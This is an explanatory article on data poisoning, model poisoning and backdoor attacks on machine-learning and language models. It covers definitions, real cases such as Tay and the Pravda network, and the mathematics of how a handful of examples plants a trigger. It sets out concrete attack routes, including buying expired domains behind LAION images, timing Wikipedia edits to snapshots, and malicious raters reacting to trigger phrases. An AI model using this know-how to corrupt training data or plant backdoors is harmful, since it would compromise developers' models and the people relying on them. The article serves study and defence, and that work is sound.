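# Data poisoning, poisoned models and backdoor attacks

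## What do data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoor mean?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, to change how the finished model behaves. It is a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-dependent nature of such models. Two related terms often discussed with it, "model poisoning" and "backdoor", overlap with data poisoning but are not synonyms for it, and writers disagree about what "model poisoning" covers.

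### How training works

The training examples for a spam filter are emails, each labelled as spam or legitimate. The filter's parameters are the numbers it uses to compute the probability that an email is spam. A very simple filter has one parameter per word, so a high value for "lottery" raises the spam score of every email that contains the word. A neural network can have billions of parameters, also called weights, and individual weights rarely have such a clear meaning. The loss measures how far the filter's outputs are from the labels. For example, a filter that gives a 5% chance of spam to an email labelled spam has a high loss on that email.

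Training consists of many gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss on the batch, $\nabla L$ for its slope and $\eta$ for the size of the step. If an email that contains "invoice" is labeled spam, the step tends to raise the parameter for "invoice". The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the email or whether the label is right.

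Developers train large models in phases. Pretraining is the first and much larger run, on general data such as text from the web. Fine-tuning is a later run that shapes the model for a particular job. For example, a company could build a spam filter by downloading a language model that someone else pretrained and fine-tuning it on its own labelled emails. An attacker could interfere with the web text, the emails, the downloaded model or the code that runs the training.

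### Data poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Removing examples is also data poisoning, but it has had little attention. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all the attacks in the literature insert or substitute examples.

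The crudest version is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies examples with false labels, such as spam labeled "legitimate". Often the attacker can't control the labels. Someone who submits a malicious file to a threat-intelligence service chooses the file, but the label comes from antivirus signatures. Clean-label poisoning works within that limit by using corrupted examples whose labels look correct. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam that contained long sequences of words from legitimate email. The label "spam" is correct for these messages, but a filter that trains on enough of them starts to block ordinary mail that contains the same words.

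That attack is availability poisoning, which is meant to make a model so much worse on most inputs that nobody can use it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey that inspired NIST's classification of poisoning attacks, calls this "indiscriminate" poisoning. Targeted poisoning changes the output only on a few chosen inputs, such as messages from one supplier. Data poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular signal appears in the input.

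The attack budget is the amount of training data the attacker controls, given as a count or a share. The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are corrupt. Fifty corrupt emails make a rate of 0.5% in a training set of 10,000, but only 0.005% in a set of a million. An attack that needs a fixed count and one that needs a fixed rate may therefore require similar numbers of corrupt examples on a small training set, but on a large one the fixed-rate attack requires far more.

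### Two uses of "model poisoning"

In the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, model poisoning attacks "attempt to directly modify the trained ML model" to add malicious functionality. The attacker changes the parameters, and the training data may be clean. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post that introduces a scanner for such models, uses the term to mean embedding a hidden behaviour in the model's weights during training, which an attacker can do with corrupt training data. If someone plants documents on the web and a developer pretrains on them, the incident is therefore data poisoning but not model poisoning in NIST's sense, and both in Microsoft's.

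In Microsoft's use of the terms, data poisoning can cause model poisoning, but NIST treats them as alternative ways to attack a model, so neither has to come first.

Other writers distinguish these terms differently. Fendley and colleagues do so by who runs the training. In their scheme, a data poisoner supplies corrupt data and the victim trains on it, whereas a model poisoner alters the training procedure, and possibly the data as well, then supplies the finished model. Cinà and colleagues instead use "data poisoning" broadly enough to include attackers who gain some control over the learning process because the victim has outsourced it. NIST's own usage is not quite consistent either, since its chapter on generative AI applies "model poisoning" to any maliciously designed pretrained model that an attacker offers to others, however the attacker made it.

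The EU's AI Act uses "model poisoning" in a narrower sense. Article 15, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". Here the poisoned model is a component that exists before the victim's own training starts, like the language model that the company downloaded for its spam filter. The requirement covers high-risk AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, it applies from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

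Sources also disagree about whether malicious code counts as model poisoning. Microsoft treats tampering with code as malware instead. In such an attack, the user loads an infected model file and the attacker's program runs on the user's machine. Vassilev and colleagues count malicious code from a supplier as model poisoning. The sensible test is whether the code changes what the model outputs. If a file steals passwords but the spam filter inside it still sorts mail correctly, that is a security breach, but the filter has not been poisoned.

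Two separate terms avoid this confusion. *Direct model poisoning* means altering a model's parameters, parameter updates, code or architecture instead of its data, which is roughly how NIST uses "model poisoning". A *poisoned model* is a trained model containing behaviour an attacker put there, by any method. Someone who trains a model on examples they have corrupted and then gives it away is using the mechanism of data poisoning without its main constraint, because they can corrupt as large a share of the data as they like.

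### Backdoors

A backdoor is attacker-chosen behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. NIST's online glossary entry for *backdoor poisoning attack* likewise refers to behaviour that appears "in response to inputs that follow a particular backdoor pattern". Neither wording mentions whether the attacker introduces the behaviour through data, weights or code.

A backdoored model $f$ treats an ordinary input $x$ much as a clean model would, but gives the attacker's chosen output on $T(x)$, where $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger. Researchers measure this with clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. They also use attack success rate for targeted poisoning, with the targeted inputs in place of the triggered ones.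 A spam filter with a working backdoor scores high on both measures because it sorts normal mail well and lets through any message that contains a certain odd string.

Besides odd strings, triggers can be everyday objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings researchers have used in face recognition. In text, Fendley and colleagues distinguish fixed edits, such as inserting a given word, from changes to meaning or form, such as restructuring a sentence. They also allow for an "identity trigger", where $T$ leaves the input unchanged and the attacker expects the poisoned behaviour on certain natural inputs. Under this formalism, targeted poisoning is a limiting case of triggered poisoning. The usual distinction, that a targeted attack adds no trigger to its inputs, is clear for a single chosen image but less clear for a whole topic. If a language model slants its answers whenever a user mentions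 a certain politician, the topic acts as the trigger, even though no attacker has changed the user's question.

Some authors define backdoors by how they are inserted. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) presents them as a special type of data poisoning. But it then sorts backdoor and data poisoning attacks into input-based attacks, which modify the training set, and weight-based, inference-based and agent-based attacks. That classification is hard to reconcile with the definition.

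NIST's taxonomy makes it easier to see how these terms relate because it classifies what attackers want separately from what they control. Attackers of predictive systems may want to stop the system from being useful (availability breakdown), make it produce the outputs they want (integrity violation) or compromise privacy. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means circumventing restrictions on what a model may produce. Attackers may control the training data, the model, the test inputs or the source code, among other things. The taxonomy also classifies attackers by knowledge, from white-box attackers, who know the whole system, to black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about how it works.

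The table below includes only the parts that concern poisoning, with examples from Vassilev and colleagues. Its middle row comes from federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train on their own data and send parameter updates to a server, which combines them into one shared model.

| What the attacker alters | General degradation | Targeted error | Triggered behaviour |
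|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Spam full of ordinary words makes a filter block legitimate mail | Subtly altered training images, correctly labelled, make a classifier mislabel a chosen image | Training images with a small patch and a changed label make a classifier give that label to any image with the patch |
| Parameters or updates | Malicious clients send updates that lower the shared model's accuracy | A malicious client substitutes an update that makes the shared model err on a few inputs | Malicious updates make the shared model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger |
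| Code or architecture | – | Tampering with the randomness in training lowers accuracy on chosen classes | A malicious change to the network's structure makes it respond to a trigger |

Data poisoning is the first row of the table and backdoors are the last column, so they overlap in one cell. A backdoor can come from altered parameters or architecture without any corrupt training examples, and data poisoning can ruin a model or change a single decision without planting a trigger. The attack in the empty cell is still possible, since anyone who can rewrite the training code can spoil the resulting model.

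### Attacks on a finished model

Poisoning happens before or during training and changes the resulting model. Two better-known kinds of attack, evasion and prompt injection, work through the input and don't change the model's parameters. In evasion, the attacker modifies an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In prompt injection, the attacker uses untrusted text to override the application designer's instructions. This can work because a language model receives instructions and other text through the same channel. The injection is indirect when the text is in a document or web page that the system reads while it runs.

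The same content can poison a model's training data or attack the finished model, depending on whether it reaches the model during or after training. A spam message padded with innocent words may get past a finished filter, which is evasion. If the sender is counting on the operator to add the message to the next training set, it is also data poisoning. Planted text on a web page can be used for prompt injection when an assistant opens the page to answer a question, and for data poisoning when a developer scrapes it for pretraining. The injection normally stops having an effect once the page is out of the assistant's context, but deleting the page after training does not change the trained model.

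Backdoors can look like evasion, because the attacker usually has to place a trigger in the input. Unlike evasion, a backdoor works because somebody has already prepared the model to link that trigger to the attacker's chosen output. A clean copy of the model has not learned this link.

### From worm signatures to language models

The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, targeted defences against computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. These defences examined suspicious network traffic and derived a signature, a pattern for recognising the worm. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that an attacker could mislead Polygraph, one of these signature generators, by sending fake suspicious traffic with invented regularities. The attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both were availability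 attacks and assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm, the features and the training data.

A 2012 attack targeted the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of examples with a boundary. Instead of designing the poison by hand, the attacker uses optimisation to search for the training point that will do the most damage. This requires working out how training on each candidate point would change the victim's classifier.

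BadNets introduced backdoors in 2017 with an attack on image classifiers that used a small patch as the trigger. Concurrent work blended the trigger into the image, and later work produced backdoors whose poisoned examples kept their correct labels. By 2020 researchers had applied the method to language models, at first by inserting character strings such as "cf" that made a classifier give the wrong answer.

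Attacks on models that generate text no longer fit that template. The attacker may want the model to insult someone, recommend insecure code or stop refusing requests when the input contains a password-like phrase. The poison may enter through pretraining text, the example answers used in fine-tuning or the human ratings that developers use to steer a model's behaviour. A classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is easy to count because each output is right or wrong, but generated prose may have no single correct answer. Fendley and colleagues therefore replace the accuracy figure with a set of measures of ordinary performance. To test whether the attack succeeded, they use a function that checks whether the output has the intended property, such as containing an insult.

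## How does corrupted data get into a training set?

Most research on data poisoning starts from the assumption that the attacker can already change the training data, and examines the effects. How hard it is to get corrupted data into a training set depends on who can write to each of its sources. Developers typically pretrain language models on scraped web pages, ready-made datasets, encyclopedias and code. They then fine-tune the models on text and ratings from paid workers, and sometimes on conversations with users or the outputs of other models.

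### Scraped web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, but the page still has to reach a training set. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects roughly two billion pages in each monthly crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched this archive for state propaganda and found that how a site was built made a large difference to whether its text was captured. Glassbridge, a network of sites distributing Chinese state media, mostly uses pages whose text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's bot doesn't run scripts, so the copies DFRLab checked contained no article text.

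Developers usually remove duplicates from crawled text and filter it for quality. This gets rid of a lot of spam, but a fluent false article may pass. Developers also have no trusted original to compare a crawled page with, and no editor reviews changes across the web.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance that security agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand published in May 2025. It suggests trusting a scraped item, such as an image with its caption, only when it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to control many of them. This works only if the sites are independent, since one operator can publish the same article on a hundred domains. The guidance advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly until there is a better way to establish trust. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*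 (2025), which announced the guidance, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

### Public datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to guarantee that corrupt examples end up in a dataset. One affects large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download them again from the original sites.

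The images at the listed addresses can change after the list is published. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and a later user see different content. The attacker can't alter the captions or add addresses to the list.

To measure the opportunity for attackers, they counted the images on expired domains and looked up the prices of the domains that were for sale. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. The table gives their results for five datasets. The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds.

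| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

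The download figures come from domains the researchers bought, six for each of ten datasets. They logged incoming requests and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake a particular picture for an apple, for example, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples with that picture. A model trained on the altered copy gave the wrong label to 60% of the pictures they targeted, although each attack corrupted only 0.00025% of the data.

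The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every image, the user's software can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, began publishing hashes after the researchers warned them, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

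People who download a dataset have a practical reason to skip the hash check. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others had presumably just been resized or recompressed, and a strict check discards them all.

Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points seem right, since the weakness is elementary but was almost universal.

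### Encyclopedias

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape the live site, so developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which come out twice a month for the English edition. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

The snapshot software goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues, who called this attack frontrunning poisoning, compared past snapshots with the public edit history and concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. Roughly 32% of the reversals they studied took longer than that. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English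 Wikipedia's articles.

The 6.5% is a share of articles, not words. It assumes that Wikipedia doesn't block the attacker's accounts or limit how fast they edit, though the researchers thought it probably would. The NSA and its partners repeat the figure as what attackers could achieve, without that caveat. The estimate could also be too low for someone interested in only a few articles, because it allows one attempt per article and they could keep trying. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Across the other languages in the study, the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

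The effect on a model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 1.5% of the Pile, a well-known text dataset, so an attacker who replaced every word in 6.5% of its articles would control roughly 0.1% of the Pile. For BERT, an early language model that took over 75% of its training words from Wikipedia, the same calculation gives nearly 5%. An attacker may need far less than either share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

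Carlini and colleagues proposed either visiting the articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for a day or so and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

### Code, contractors and ratings

Anyone can open an account on a public code host and publish a project, much as they can publish elsewhere on the web. The maintainers of an established project review proposed changes, but nobody has to approve a new project, and a model developer who scrapes the whole site may collect both reviewed and unreviewed code. Automated tests can reject code that doesn't run, but they are less help against insecure code that works.

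Fine-tuning data has fewer authors. Developers often hire outside contractors to write example questions and answers, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors. A dishonest contractor would control both the question and the answer, but would be easier to catch than an anonymous web publisher, because the developer knows whom it paid and can have someone else check the work. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of web poisoning.

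Developers also pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A malicious rater could choose the harmful answer whenever the question contains a particular phrase. The developer can give the same pair of answers to several raters, but honest people also disagree about which is better, so an odd rating is weak evidence of malice. The NSA and its partners recommend that anyone who revises a dataset, including one of ratings, digitally sign the change. A signature helps trace a bad example to a person, but it can't show that the person was honest.

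### User interactions

Some systems learn from their users, and the best-known real attacks exploited this. Vassilev and colleagues describe three. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post offensive messages. At around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to change what Gmail's spam filter let through. In the third case, attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, would misclassify it.

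Vassilev and colleagues note that all three systems were continuously updated. The attackers could send examples to a running system, see whether its behaviour changed, and adjust. By contrast, someone who plants a web page for a future pretraining run may wait a year to find out whether any developer used it.

Current chatbots mostly don't learn from each message as it arrives. A developer that trains on conversations generally stores them first, which leaves time to filter them. The joint guidance calls for retesting a model whenever developers incorporate user feedback into it, and for holding that feedback to the same security standards as other training data.

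### Outputs of other models

A developer can have one model write training examples for another, or build on a model someone else trained. Whoever controls the first model can then influence the second, and so can anyone who poisoned the first model's data. The NSA and its partners warn that when corrupt data compromises a model, it can also compromise every model built on that one. They advise buyers to ask suppliers for a formal assurance that their training data contained no known compromised material. Because the assurance covers only known material, a supplier who has missed the poison can still give it in good faith.

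### Protest poisoning

Some people want to poison models in protest at the use of their work. Nightshade, a tool that researchers in Chicago presented in 2023, alters an image in ways that people can't see but an image model can learn from. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* describes it as self-defence for artists and gives the example of a model that learns to confuse dogs with cats. Artists need no special access to use it, because developers scrape the altered images into their training sets. The method can probably work on a model that trains on enough altered images, but no commercial image generator is publicly known to have got worse because of it.

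Other campaigners target text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their aim as making the chatbots useless, and warns of collateral damage. The visible successes don't depend on corrupting training data. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, reports that in February Google's AI Overviews described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as wearing a top hat and speaking Cantonese. AI Overviews uses search results to write its summaries, so it can repeat a joke from a web page that was never in the model's training data. Wilkowski doubts that methods like this count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

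### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish large volumes of pro-Kremlin material. UTS (2025) calls the network the best-documented example of "AI grooming", which means seeding the web with false claims to influence chatbots, but also asks whether the alarm is a moral panic. According to Ridl, the French agency Viginum found that links to the network's sites had been systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles.

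Much of the evidence concerns what chatbots retrieve. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the NewsGuard statement in the article refers to "the retrieved data" of chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Pravda story minutes after it appears, and the chatbot's operator can stop this by blocking the site.

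*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found little evidence of grooming and instead attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in the available information. If reliable outlets haven't covered a claim, a search may turn up only the sites that spread it. The network could still be harmful, since a propagandist can look for such gaps and fill them.

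The most direct evidence about training data comes from DFRLab, which found only 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To test whether such propaganda had reached a model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. But its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so the test couldn't show whether any model had learned from the network.

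The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It reproduced none of the text the researchers tried from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered these pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

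DFRLab's evidence supports the claim that state propaganda has entered a model's training data, which is narrower than its conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". A model can recite an RT article when given its first sentence and still reject the article's claim when a user asks about it. The 250-document result also doesn't settle how much effect 40,000 Pravda pages would have. In that experiment, the models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger that had no other meaning, whereas the effect of a false claim about the war in Ukraine also depends on everything else in the training data about the war.

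### Has anyone poisoned a deployed language model?

Users corrupted Tay, a public chatbot, but it learned directly from them and was much simpler than today's models. No public investigation appears to have traced a deployed large language model's behaviour to documents that someone planted in its web training data to cause that behaviour.

Poisoning attacks may be rare, but outsiders are also badly placed to find them. Most developers don't publish their training data, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Even where the data is public, searches have been narrow. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in two image datasets and found only a domain that a speculator had bought to show advertisements. Their method could not have detected a poisoned text corpus.

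The Pravda question should be easier to answer. A developer whose training data includes the network's pages could train two smaller models, one with those pages and one without, and ask both about the network's claims with web search turned off. A consistent difference between their answers would show that the pages changed what the model learned.

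## How does training turn corrupted data into a poisoned model?

Suppose a training set contains $n$ clean examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and $m$ corrupted ones $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_m$, and let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on one example of a model with parameters $\theta$. The training program makes no distinction between them and looks for parameters that make the total loss small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\tilde z_j, \theta)$$

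The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each corrupted example adds its own gradient to every update it takes part in. For a batch of $B$ examples, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta) + \sum_{\text{corrupted}} \nabla \ell(\tilde z_j, \theta)\Big]$$

with both sums running over the examples in that batch.

A corrupted example usually has a large gradient at first, because the model gets it wrong, and a smaller one as the model learns to fit it. Its lasting effect depends on how clean examples change the same parameters. A few emails falsely labelled as spam may raise the parameter for "invoice", but legitimate invoices lower it again. If the corrupted emails also contain a nonsense word that appears nowhere else, no clean email changes the parameter for that word.

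### A worked example

A linear model with two features shows how much this matters. The task feature $x$ equals the correct label, which is either +1 or −1. The trigger feature $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model outputs the sign of $wx + vt$, where $w$ and $v$ are its weights.

In the $n$ clean examples, $t = 0$ and the label is $x$. The attacker adds $m$ examples with $x = 1$, $t = 1$ and the false label −1. Training minimises the summed squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which developers often add to stop a model from fitting its data too closely:

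$$n(w-1)^2 + m(w+v+1)^2 + \lambda(w^2+v^2)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$v = -\frac{m(1+w)}{m+\lambda}, \qquad w = \frac{n-k}{n+k+\lambda}, \qquad k = \frac{m\lambda}{m+\lambda}$$

Since $k$ is always smaller than $\lambda$, a large $n$ keeps $w$ close to 1 whatever the attacker does. The trigger weight is then about $-2m/(m+\lambda)$. When the input has $x = 1$ and the trigger is present, the model computes

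$$w + v \approx \frac{\lambda - m}{\lambda + m}$$

This becomes negative, and the answer flips, once $m$ exceeds $\lambda$. That threshold does not depend on the number of clean examples. The table gives the exact solutions for $\lambda = 10$.

| Clean examples | Corrupted examples | Poisoning rate | $w$ | $v$ | Output with trigger | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.998 | −0.666 | 0.332 | Fails |
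| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.998 | −1.332 | −0.334 | Succeeds |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.0005% | 1.000 | −0.667 | 0.333 | Fails |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.002% | 1.000 | −1.333 | −0.333 | Succeeds |

In all four cases, the model answers every clean input correctly because $w$ is positive. Five poisoned examples fail to create a backdoor when they make up 0.05% of the training data, but 20 succeed even when their share is 25 times smaller.

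Without the trigger feature, the corrupted examples just mislabel $x = 1$. The weight that minimises the loss is about $(n-m)/(n+m)$, so the attacker needs more corrupted examples than clean ones to make it negative. Adding a constant term would let the model fit $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ separately. If the clean data were split evenly between them, the attacker would then need about half as many corrupted examples, which is still a fixed share of the data.

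An attacker needs few corrupted examples to implant a rare trigger because clean data does not contradict it. The clean examples even help the attacker by pulling $w$ back towards 1 after each corrupted example lowers it. The model can then fit the false labels only by making the trigger weight more negative.

A stronger trigger also reduces the number of examples required. If the trigger feature has the value $a$ instead of 1, the answer flips when $ma^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 10$ a single example with $a = 4$ is enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that one sufficiently large corrupted example can backdoor a linear classifier trained with a summed loss. Their attacker doesn't see any clean examples but knows the size of the training set, the strength of the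 penalty and a limit on how large clean inputs can be. If clean data has no component in the direction of the poison, the required size doesn't depend on $n$, and the poisoned model behaves identically to a clean one on ordinary inputs. Otherwise, the size their proof requires can grow roughly in proportion to $n$. An example thousands of times larger than the rest would be easy to notice, and they did not study whether a defender could detect it.

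### Count or share?

The fixed threshold depends on two assumptions of the example. One is that training adds up the losses. If training instead averages them over the whole dataset without changing the penalty, the penalty becomes $n + m$ times stronger relative to each example, and the threshold is again a share of the dataset. With a penalty of 0.001 on the averaged loss, the attacker needs about 10 corrupted examples when $n$ is 10,000 and about 1,000 when $n$ is a million.

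The calculation also assumes that $t$ is exactly zero in clean data. Suppose instead that it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, as it might if the trigger were a faint pattern that ordinary images sometimes resemble. A large trigger weight then causes errors on clean examples, so training on them pushes the weight down. The threshold rises from $\lambda$ to about $\lambda + 0.01n$, which is about 110 corrupted examples for $n = 10{,}000$ and about 10,000 for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$.

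Developers of large models usually average the loss over each batch, and they may go through the data only once. The number of corrupted examples needed can then again be independent of the size of the training set. Suppose training on the worked example takes one example at a time, with a step size of 0.1, no penalty, and starting weights of $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. The first corrupted example lowers both weights by 0.4. Clean examples then restore $w$, but their gradient for $v$ is zero, so $v$ stays at −0.4. If there are enough clean examples between the corrupted ones to restore $w$ each time, the output with the trigger falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18. The fourth corrupted example therefore flips the answer, whether the training set contains ten thousand clean examples or a million. A penalty would slowly shrink $v$ between corrupted examples, so they would have less effect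 when spaced further apart.

### Room for an extra rule

The attack on the two-feature model works because the model can follow the attacker's rule without giving up the correct one. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turns this into a general condition based on *memorization capacity*. This is the largest number of groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that a type of model could label in any way while still classifying all ordinary data correctly.

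For a backdoor, the relevant groups are the inputs an attacker can make by adding a trigger. Manoj and Blum proved that, in their framework, a backdoor attack is possible if the model's capacity for such groups is at least one and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ separate triggers at once. The model in the worked example has a capacity of one, and removing the trigger feature reduces it to zero.

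More generally, if a linear classifier has $d$ features but ordinary data varies in only $s$ independent directions, its memorization capacity is at least $d - s$. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, a random direction is likely to work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the directions in which the data varies. In one example of zero capacity, all of a linear classifier's possible inputs lie in a region that ordinary data fills, so any change to the classifier's answers there would also produce errors on ordinary data.

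The proof assumes that training finds a classifier with no errors on the combined clean and corrupted data. The number of corrupted examples it requires depends on how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be and how flexible the type of model is, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate approaches zero as the clean data grows. For a large neural network, that number would be enormous, because the proof covers every classifier that fits the training data, including very contrived ones. The theory is therefore more useful for showing when a backdoor is possible than for estimating how many examples it takes.

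### The attacker's problem

In the worked example, the attacker could write the corrupted examples by hand. This is harder when somebody else assigns the labels, or when the attacker wants to change the model's answer on a specific image without adding a trigger to it. The attacker then has to search for training data that has the desired effect.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, wrote this as a two-level optimisation problem. In slightly more general notation, it is

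$$\min_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{C}} A\big(\hat\theta(\tilde D)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(\tilde D) \in \arg\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{i} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \sum_{j} \ell(\tilde z_j, \theta)\Big]$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training run, which produces the parameters $\hat\theta(\tilde D)$ from the clean data and the corrupted data $\tilde D$. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of $\tilde D$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the changes the attacker can make, such as altering at most 500 images by no more than a certain amount per pixel. The function $A$ is low when the attacker gets what they want. For targeted poisoning, it is the loss on the target image with the attacker's label in place of the true one. For availability poisoning, it could be the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. For a backdoor, it could combine the loss on triggered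 inputs with the attacker's label and the ordinary loss on clean inputs.

The inner problem can be solved with algebra for the two-feature model. A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker has to train a network to test each candidate for $\tilde D$. To see how to improve a candidate, the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through every update of the training run. The attacker also doesn't know the random starting weights or the order of the batches, and a different run may end at quite different parameters.

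MetaPoison, a method from 2020, follows only a couple of updates at a time and averages the results over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues calculated that this takes as much computation as 8,893 ordinary passes through the training data. They estimated that on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the method would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Three approximations avoid most of this computation.

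### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The technique comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For the summed loss used here, adding an example $\tilde z$ to a model with trained parameters $\hat\theta$ changes them by approximately

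$$-H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \hat\theta)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$. Where the loss rises steeply, other training examples resist the change. Where it is nearly flat, one example can move the parameters a long way.

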